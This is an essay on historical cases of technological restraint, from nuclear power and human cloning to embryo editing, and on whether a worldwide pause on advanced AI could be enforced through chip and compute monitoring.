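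The restraint was never worldwide, either. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster prompted a referendum, but China and India are building dozens of reactors. Heninger nevertheless argues that American regulation slowed nuclear research everywhere. His evidence is that countries building reactors today still use types that engineers developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed reactor follows a German one that started up in 1967. A leading country that stops developing a technology may slow advances elsewhere without preventing other countries from copying existing designs.

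American policy on nuclear power has now reversed. In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders that aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The regulator has since started to approve new kinds of plant. On 30 September 2026, World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported a permit for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. In November the regulator issued a permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow site in Texas, which Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) counts as the third for an advanced reactor this year. Permits do not guarantee working plants, and Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, finds that costs are still high and some projects still in trouble. If the recovery lasts,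 the United States will have held back from nuclear expansion for about half a century before resuming it.

### Human reproductive cloning

To clone a person, a doctor would put the nucleus of one of that person's cells into an egg and implant the resulting embryo in a womb. The child would be that person's genetic twin, born later. In early 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Within weeks, American legislators proposed bans on human cloning in Congress and in the states (Abel 1998).

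Human cloning has since become "one of the most widely outlawed activities on the planet", according to the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whose comments on a book defending it are quoted in BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic*. It is not illegal everywhere. The federal bills of 1997 never became law, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Nobody has credibly reported a birth since, so the restraint has lasted nearly 30 years and is worldwide in practice.

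It's less clear that anyone has given up much by not cloning people. Robertson's *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited* (2000) argues that cloning would have legitimate uses once research on animals and embryos had shown that it would produce healthy children. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), which opposes the practice, discusses its claimed benefits, such as avoiding bad genes, selecting good ones and providing matched tissue for transplants. Most people who want a child have other ways to get one, including IVF, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption. Governments have little to gain either. Heninger notes that no army has cloned its best soldiers, but a cloned soldier would take as long to grow up as any other.

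Concern for others was a large part of the reason for the bans on human cloning. Cloned animals have high death rates before birth and often suffer from defects afterwards, and doctors could only find out whether human clones would do better by experimenting on the cloned children. Many people also find the idea repugnant. Caplan, however, argues that abortion politics drove the bans. Cloning for stem-cell research involved destroying embryos, which gave opponents of abortion their own reason to outlaw anything called cloning. The case meets the test of motive fairly well but does rather badly on the test of incentive.

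### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

Of these technologies, atmospheric nuclear testing was the most clearly feasible, because governments had already done it hundreds of times. By the early 1960s, fallout from American, Soviet and British tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth around the world. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until October 1980. In the 46 years from then to late 2026, every test was underground, including those by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

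These governments were in an arms race and had a strong incentive to test, but the treaty still let them test underground. American weapons laboratories found this a serious limitation for the largest warheads, but they still managed to improve and update their designs. The governments gave up a cheaper, dirtier way of testing and kept most of the military value.

Countries did lose something under the test bans. Heninger thinks the bans have probably helped to stop nuclear weapons from becoming more powerful, and the largest nuclear explosion ever was a Soviet test in 1961. The treaty was not the only reason, since the armed forces also had less use for enormous warheads once their missiles became more accurate. The treaty also hindered some civilian projects, including Project Orion, a spacecraft that would have been propelled by a series of nuclear explosions.

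The governments were partly concerned for their own citizens, who also drank milk contaminated by fallout. AI Impacts' definition calls for downsides that fall on other people, but fallout affected everyone. France comes closer to the definition. It tested in the Pacific, far from most French voters, and moved its tests underground after protests from other Pacific countries and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought at the International Court of Justice.

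### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. The main reason to think it would work is that large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. In its study of geoengineering, AI Impacts estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and avoid roughly $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage worldwide by mid-century. Side effects such as reduced solar power output might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

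On these numbers, solar geoengineering would be the most valuable technology the world has ever declined to use, but a country acting alone would gain much less. AI Impacts estimates a large country's net gain at about $10 billion a year. Coastal cities could protect themselves with levees for a similar price or less, and oil companies would gain little after the backlash. Most of the trillions of dollars in benefits would also come later. Particles in the stratosphere take effect within months or years, so a government that wants the benefits in 2050 does not need to start in 2026.

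This explains why nobody has deployed the technology, but not why there has been so little research. Before 2006 there was a taboo on publishing about it, and only one or two papers came out each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, wrote in its defence, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. AI Impacts counted two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the work, which made it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments, working with indigenous groups where they could.

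Large countries seem unwilling to use the technology until outdoor experiments show that the risks are small, but one argument against the experiments is that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

Opponents worry about harm to other people, since the particles would spread over countries that had no say. These worries are contested. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of letting the climate go on warming. Tang and Kemp (2024) warn in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that the unforeseen consequences could be dramatic. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* that in September 2025 more than 40 experts judged geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. One of their concerns was that heating the stratosphere could change wind patterns and make winters warmer in northern Eurasia. If these experts are right, the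 trillions were never available and the case fails the test of feasibility.

The taboo on geoengineering has weakened considerably. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes a growing tendency to present it as an emergency remedy, now that global warming is overshooting its agreed limits. A British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments, and an American start-up has been releasing small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons since 2022. No government has tried to cool the planet in the 52 years since the first proposals, as dated by AI Impacts. The restraint on research looks much less secure than the restraint on use.

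### Which cases were both worldwide and valuable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, concedes that the historical analogies are imperfect and that they often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits. If that pattern is general, worldwide restraint should be most common where a technology had little commercial or military value, or where people had an alternative.

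| Technology | Who held back, and for how long | Worldwide? | Valuable to those who held back? | Substitutes | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | United States: no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 that a utility finished | No | Yes, perhaps $16 billion a year | Coal and gas | No |
| Reproductive cloning | Everyone, as far as anyone knows, since 1997 | Yes | Slightly | IVF, donors, adoption | No |
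| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Three powers from 1963, everyone since 1980 | Yes | Somewhat | Underground tests | Only slightly |
| Solar geoengineering | Every government, since the 1970s | Yes, for deployment | About $10 billion a year for a large country, mostly in future | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | In part |

The expectation fits cloning and atmospheric nuclear tests fairly well. It also fits the best-known environmental ban, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These chemicals were valuable in refrigerators and spray cans, but manufacturers could replace them with others, so people did not have to give up refrigerators.

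A substitute isn't enough by itself to hold back a technology, however. American utilities had coal and gas, but so did everyone else, and nuclear power still spread to dozens of countries because some governments wanted energy independence or cheap electricity more than they feared accidents.

Solar geoengineering is the main exception. Its potential benefit is enormous and the only substitute costs far more, yet every government has held back. Challenge trials for covid vaccines were another exception for a time. The world went without them during an emergency in which a month's delay meant many more deaths and no other method was as quick. But researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

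In both exceptions, most of the benefit would have gone to the public and only a small part to whoever took the risk. That suggests a narrower version of the expectation, based on the value to the particular company or government that could go ahead. None of the four cases shows every capable country passing up a large gain that it could have kept for itself.

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them are recent. Heninger notes that most of the evidence concerns worldwide pauses of about 50 years, and he thinks it is useful for judging a pause of 100 years but much less useful for one of 1,000. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, so they are not a clear case of the world giving up a weapon of real military interest, even though nearly every state has renounced them.

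## Restraint that broke down or was reversed

To judge whether a halt can be permanent, we also need to know how halts end. In six well-documented cases, restraint ended because scientists or officials wrote rules to replace it, a government cheated, foreigners arrived with better weapons, or investors and politicians became interested again.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that governments turned into indefinite bans. Barnett puts two halts on biological research, from 1974 and 2014, in the first group, and atmospheric nuclear testing, human cloning and human embryo editing in the second. Embryo editing doesn't fit well, because a scientist had already broken the norm against it five years before Barnett wrote.

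### Lifted once rules existed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The committee could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows the whole field complied.

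The letter also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and ended the full moratorium after seven months, agreeing that most of the work could resume with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years.

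There were early signs that the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments would be short. The scientists who called for it wanted to do the experiments themselves, and Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, opened two months before the federal safety guidelines came out. The feared accidents did not happen, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Local politics could have made the halt longer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about laboratories at Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier work, then extended it before settling on an ordinance in February 1977.

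The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other microbes new abilities and sometimes makes dangerous ones more dangerous. In January 2012, after a public dispute over influenza experiments, the leading researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. In October 2014, after a run of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such research on influenza and two other respiratory viruses, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

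The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board reported in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months. The NIH had already exempted some projects, a sign that officials did not mean to end the research for good. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

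Both halts ended once there were rules setting the terms on which the research could resume, and nobody had to prove that it was safe. The Swiss moratorium on modified crops also depended on unfinished rules, but it is still in force. The outcomes probably differed because the American scientists badly wanted to resume their work and helped write the rules, while few Swiss farmers were eager to grow modified maize.

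### Broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, was expanding its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

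The Soviet Union never stopped its biological weapons programme, and it hid this for about twenty years. The clearest warning came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said publicly that it suspected a leak but could not prove one, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

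Cheating on the treaty was easy because it provided for no inspectors and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Distrust also helped keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, the decision that encouraged Bill Joy.

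The treaty survived the scandal. The United States did not restart its programme, and most countries that had not yet joined did so later. The treaty failed to rid the world of biological weapons, but it probably reduced the number of countries making them.

### Ended by outside competition

The Tokugawa firearms policy that Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog describes as a ban was not one. If it had been, it would be the longest restraint on record for a weapon of obvious value.

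Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies in the country's civil wars came to depend on them. After the Tokugawa family won control in the early 1600s, it concentrated gun-making in a few places and required official permission for orders. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He described a warrior class devoted to the sword that turned away from a superior weapon, and he thought the nuclear powers could learn from this.

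Historians of Japan doubt that the country gave up guns. The shoguns kept theirs, and so did the regional lords. In a 2009 article, David Howell described guns in the Tokugawa period as ordinary farm tools, which villagers used to drive off boar and deer. The Tokugawa policy looks more like gun control than relinquishment, in a country that happened to be at peace. The lords had hardly any wars to fight for more than two centuries, so they had little reason to pay for better guns, and Japanese designs changed very little.

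Even this milder restraint depended on isolation. From the 1630s the shoguns tightly limited contact with foreigners, and no neighbour threatened Japan with newer weapons. In 1808 a British warship sailed into Nagasaki harbour and demanded supplies, and the local authorities were too weak to refuse. In 1842 Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, which alarmed Japanese officials. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports.

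Within fifteen years the shogunate and its opponents were both buying Western rifles. They used them against each other in the civil war of 1868, after which the shogunate was gone. Japan caught up very quickly after two centuries of slow development because it could buy what other countries had already invented. Any country that relinquished a technology while others kept developing it could do the same.

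### Reopened when interest revived

**Supersonic flight over land.** An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the agency acted because opinion surveys had found that people worried about the noise. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner in service from 1976 to 2003, flew its Atlantic routes at full speed only over the sea.

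The FAA banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, not speed itself. Nobody could reliably control booms, and researchers could not identify a level that people would accept. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that officials already thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and offered special permits partly so that someone could demonstrate it. In effect, the ban could be lifted if someone did, but no official was responsible for checking whether anyone had.

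Little happened for 45 years. The FAA proposed limits on the take-off and landing noise of supersonic aircraft in 1990, but withdrew the proposal in 1994 to allow more research. The first real sign of change came in 2018, when Congress told the agency to take the lead on rules for supersonic aircraft. The FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) then cited "renewed interest" in developing them as a reason to simplify permits for test flights.

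In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on sonic booms of 0.11 pounds of extra pressure per square foot at the ground. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong. Pilots could comply by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

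Public comment on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and the ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule. The agency has until June 2027 to settle its noise standards. According to Greenberg Traurig, the House passed a bill in March 2026 requiring the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. Like the Sanders bill, both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

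The restraint has lasted 53 years, and its likely repeal would be mild, since people on the ground would still have legal protection from loud booms. Better technology made repeal possible, but rivalry seems to have determined the timing. The FAA decided not to wait for an international noise standard, which it does not expect until about 2031, and it presents the repeal as a way for the United States to lead the world.

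**Editing human embryos.** A change to the genes of a very early embryo can end up in every cell of the person who grows from it, and that person can pass it on to children. Crispr, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA, made such changes practical in the 2010s. In April 2015 a Chinese laboratory reported the first edits to human embryos, using ones that could not have become babies. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to produce a baby this way until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions.

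The norm held for less than three years after that. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited in his laboratory. A third child followed in 2019. The Chinese government charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, a page from the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns against embryo editing.

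There were warning signs before He Jiankui's experiment. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies set out conditions under which trials of heritable genome editing might be acceptable, without requiring broad agreement in society first. He Jiankui cited its report in support of his experiment. Several American scientists knew of his plan and did not make it public.

This breach did not lead others to follow, at least not immediately. In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 halt, called for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. The three Chinese children are still the only ones publicly known.

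In 2025 three American start-ups were considering pregnancies with edited embryos, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The best funded, Preventive, has raised $30 million, and its backers include Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong (Fortune, 2025). The other two have closed, which a report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes to money problems and internal conflict. But Cathy Tie, a co-founder of one of them, started a replacement called Origin Genomics in March 2026.

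American regulations still prohibit editing embryos that could become babies (NPR, 2025), and Piquard (2026), in Le Monde's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, describes the technique as largely banned. The companies have looked for ways around these restrictions. Bootstrap Bio, one of the two that closed, may have planned trials in Honduras, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Origin Genomics promises to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. But its founder has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a legal way around the federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

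Academic restraint is also loosening. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported changing two sites in the DNA of single-celled human embryos with a gentler technique that does not cut through both strands. Nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy, but Alexis Komor, who helped to develop the technique, said that the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). By late September, Origin was trying to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). So in late 2026 the norm against edited births still holds, but there is hardly any norm against preparing for them.

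It isn't clear how strong the temptation is. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples who would pass a serious single-gene disease to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. One biotech founder told a conference in Berkeley that the technique is only good for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer, but experts doubt it would work for traits as complicated as intelligence.

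Safety is an obstacle too. An edit may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has worked on this problem, told Undark that a well-funded start-up could solve it for particular diseases in a few years.

### Why these halts ended and others have not

| Case | How long it held | New commercial value | Rivals outside | Easy to hide | Condition for lifting |
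|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Yes, almost at once | None known | Fairly | Clear: precautions and guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years 2 months | Little | Yes, anyone without American federal money | Fairly | Clear: a new policy |
| Soviet biological weapons | Not at all | None | Suspected, wrongly | Very | None |
| Tokugawa firearms | About 250 years, if it was restraint | None | Yes, decisive from 1853 | Partly | None |
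| Supersonic flight over land | 53 years so far | Yes, since about 2018 | Yes | No | Implied: no boom on the ground |
| Embryo editing for birth | Under 3 years from the 2015 summit | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, countries with laxer laws | Yes, until a birth | Vague: safety and broad agreement |

New commercial value may be the hardest of these to guard against, because it can appear after decades of little interest. For most of the time since the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, hardly anyone was pressing to do it, so the ban was easy to keep. Restraint on human cloning has held partly because nobody has found a market for it, but that could change.

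The sharpest difference between the Soviet programme and atmospheric nuclear testing is that the programme was concealed, while other governments can detect atmospheric tests from thousands of kilometres away. He Jiankui also worked in secret. Nobody could hide a supersonic airline. Rivals outside the agreement mattered most in Japan, where the government could not control what foreigners built.

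A clear condition for lifting a halt makes it shorter, which sponsors of a pause should want. A vague condition could be worse than none. The 2015 summit on human gene editing gave nobody the job of deciding when its conditions were met, and He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, decided for himself. If the aim is permanent relinquishment, though, there should be no condition for lifting the ban, and people who want the technology can then only repeal the ban or break it.

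These six cases were picked because restraint failed, so they can't show how often it fails. They do show how few people it can take to break it. One defector is enough to end permanent relinquishment, so even a small chance of defection each year adds up over centuries. The norm on embryo editing could recover from a defection in China because the birth of three edited children gave other laboratories little reason to copy the experiment. It could not have recovered if the first success had made one laboratory far more powerful than the rest, or if anyone could have downloaded the result.

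A pause can do some good even if people break it. France and China stayed outside the 1963 test ban, but it still stopped American, Soviet and British fallout. If governments agreed to pause AI for ten years and the agreement collapsed after six, safety researchers would have gained six years. But if the developers who cheat are also the least careful, and have spent those six years working in secret, the pause could leave the world worse off than if everyone had carried on in the open.

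## Whether advanced AI is harder to give up

Most of the restraints that lasted involved technologies that offered little to the companies or governments able to use them, or that nobody could use in secret. Advanced AI would be worth far more to its builders, and only part of the work of building it is easy to see. But it might also harm its builders, which was hardly true of cloning.

| Feature | Technologies the whole world held back | Advanced AI |
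|---|---|---|
| Gain to whoever goes ahead | Small, or mostly shared with the public | Potentially enormous |
| Useful products along the way | Few | At every step |
| Substitutes | Good ones for cloning and atmospheric tests | Weaker or narrower AI, for some purposes |
| Can outsiders spot a breach? | Yes for atmospheric tests, less so for cloning | Yes for large data centres, hardly for research on algorithms |
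| Who would suffer | Mostly other people | Possibly everyone, including the builders |

### Money, users and rivals

AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money at stake, whereas hardly anyone did when governments banned human cloning. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) gives that total for future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and long leases, along with some unrelated items. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

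Maas found restraint easier when a technology earned nothing until it was finished, but AI earns money at every stage of development. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than at any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet.

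All of this measures the value of existing AI, which a ban on advanced AI could leave alone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes giving up only systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and keeping "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safer systems could provide many of the same benefits but expects the sacrifice to be larger than Aguirre hopes. If he is right, tool AI is a poorer substitute than underground testing was for the nuclear powers, and companies would always have a more profitable product just beyond the legal limit.

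It's harder to put a figure on the military value, but governments already treat the leading models as a security matter. In 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear of its use in hacking and terrorism, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic had to promise more safeguards before it could release the model again. This shows that a government can stop an AI product when it wants to. It also suggests why governments may not want to stop for long, since they could use the same dangerous capabilities against their enemies.

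A country that stopped alone would soon fall behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. Nobody can recall these models once people have copied them.

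That three-month gap is strong evidence that one country can't give up advanced AI for everyone, but much weaker evidence that a worldwide ban would fail. Astral Codex Ten estimates that recent downloadable models cost more than $100 million each to train, so large companies make them, not hobbyists. Those companies are also following the leading developer. If every large developer stopped at once, the existing downloadable models would remain, but nobody would be releasing better ones.

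### What regulators could get hold of

Training a leading AI model today would be much harder to hide than the weapons programme that Soviet scientists hid inside vaccine laboratories. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI, and a typical one of that size costs $38 billion to build and equip. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them. Those factories are in the United States, in China, or in places that depend heavily on one or the other.

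The most detailed plan for using these chokepoints is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can inspect, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at a few billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

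Those are the planners' own figures for a system nobody has built. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that many of the essential monitoring systems don't exist yet. It also argues that inspectors can show that a state has broken an agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in one. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* warns that, under the plan, either power could eventually halt the chips in the other's data centres, so each would be giving its rival a way to cripple its economy.

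The case for control through chips doesn't extend to algorithms because, as Carlsmith points out, governments can monitor compute much more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any compute that inspectors have missed can do more, so an agreement that is almost fully effective at first becomes less effective even if nobody smuggles another chip.

Political support for restrictions is growing. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), the AI researcher Carl Shulman argues that the American and Chinese governments already have the power to stop their own companies from recklessly building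 something that could overthrow them. He thinks they would need to be far more convinced of the danger to do so while a foreign rival carried on.

Fear for their own survival might convince countries to give up advanced AI. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If the second country rushes, the first does better to rush too, since that lowers the risk and improves its position if humanity survives. If the second holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The usual arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

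Carlsmith's example works only if both governments believe something like his numbers. He accepts that a leader who thinks the danger is negligible will rush regardless. Barnett, also commenting on Sharpe's essay, thinks differing beliefs about the danger are the real reason AI companies seem to be racing. The people running them would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have every reason to stop at the right point, but they disagree about where that point is. Strong evidence of danger could therefore make AI easier to give up than any technology in the table. Without it, the prospect of money and military advantage will probably prevent relinquishment.

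### From cheaper computing to a police state

Barnett's case against trying to ban AI for a very long time starts from the falling price of computing. It has five steps:

1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability.
3. Small groups will therefore eventually be able to afford to build advanced AI.
4. Stopping all of them would require intrusive surveillance throughout the world.
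5. Countries that stayed outside the system could get rich by building AI, so enforcing the ban would probably take a world government.

Barnett's figure, a halving of the price of computation every two or three years, still looks about right. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of chips for a given amount of computation has recently fallen 30% a year, so it halves in just under two years. Barnett considers an international ban that raises the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, or elevenfold. At his rate, ordinary progress would cancel that increase in seven to ten years. A ban might slow progress somewhat, since AI companies are now among the chipmakers' biggest customers, but people would still want better phones and games.

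**Algorithms.** Recent evidence for this step is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary by task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls ranging from about threefold, on a hard mathematics contest, to a thousandfold.

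These are prices for using a model, not for training one, and they reflect cheaper chips and fiercer competition as well as better algorithms. By contrast, the cost of training the leading models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, because developers keep making them larger. Both trends fit Barnett's argument, which is about the cost of matching an earlier model, not of building the best one. But a 13-fold fall in the price of answers does not mean a 13-fold fall in the cost of building advanced AI.

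**Small groups.** Barnett bases this step on the human brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts. He uses Carlsmith's median estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. By age 30, a person has been learning for about 10^9 seconds, so on this estimate their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. Barnett infers that 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. If the cost has kept falling by 30% a year, it would now be around a third of that.

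Many people could have spent $1 million on training an AI in 2023, and none of them got advanced AI. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models of 2025 took between 60 and 600 times as many operations as Barnett's figure of 10^24, and they weren't advanced AI either. The brain also had a head start, since evolution shaped it for hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn. So 10^24 operations might be enough with algorithms that nobody has found, but the figure is very little help in predicting when anyone will find them.

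How long that takes depends mostly on whether algorithms keep improving during a ban. Suppose the first advanced AI would cost $10 billion to train and a small group can afford $1 million. The cost then has to fall by a factor of 10,000. If only hardware improves, at Barnett's rate, this takes 27 to 40 years. If algorithms also halve the required compute every nine months, the rate he cites for computer vision, it takes seven or eight years.

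Small groups could also pool their computers over the internet. The largest such training runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind the leading models at the end of 2025. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. But a ban on large training runs would stop the leaders from growing, and at 20-fold a year the networks would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. Epoch AI isn't sure they could keep growing that fast. It estimates that they could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the size of the biggest volunteer computing project and the money people have put into Bitcoin. The upper end of that range would be enough to match the compute behind the leading models of 2025, though not necessarily to build advanced AI.

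For now, enforcing a ban would not require monitoring people at home. Astral Codex Ten compares the chip rules in *AI 2040* with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which most people never notice. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, keep records and accept inspections. The American government already makes AI chipmakers check their customers' identities and security, under rules from January 2026 that attracted little attention. *AI 2040* would also stop companies from training new downloadable models after 2030, which the blog concedes is a real loss of freedom, but enforcing this would mean monitoring companies rather than searching people's laptops.

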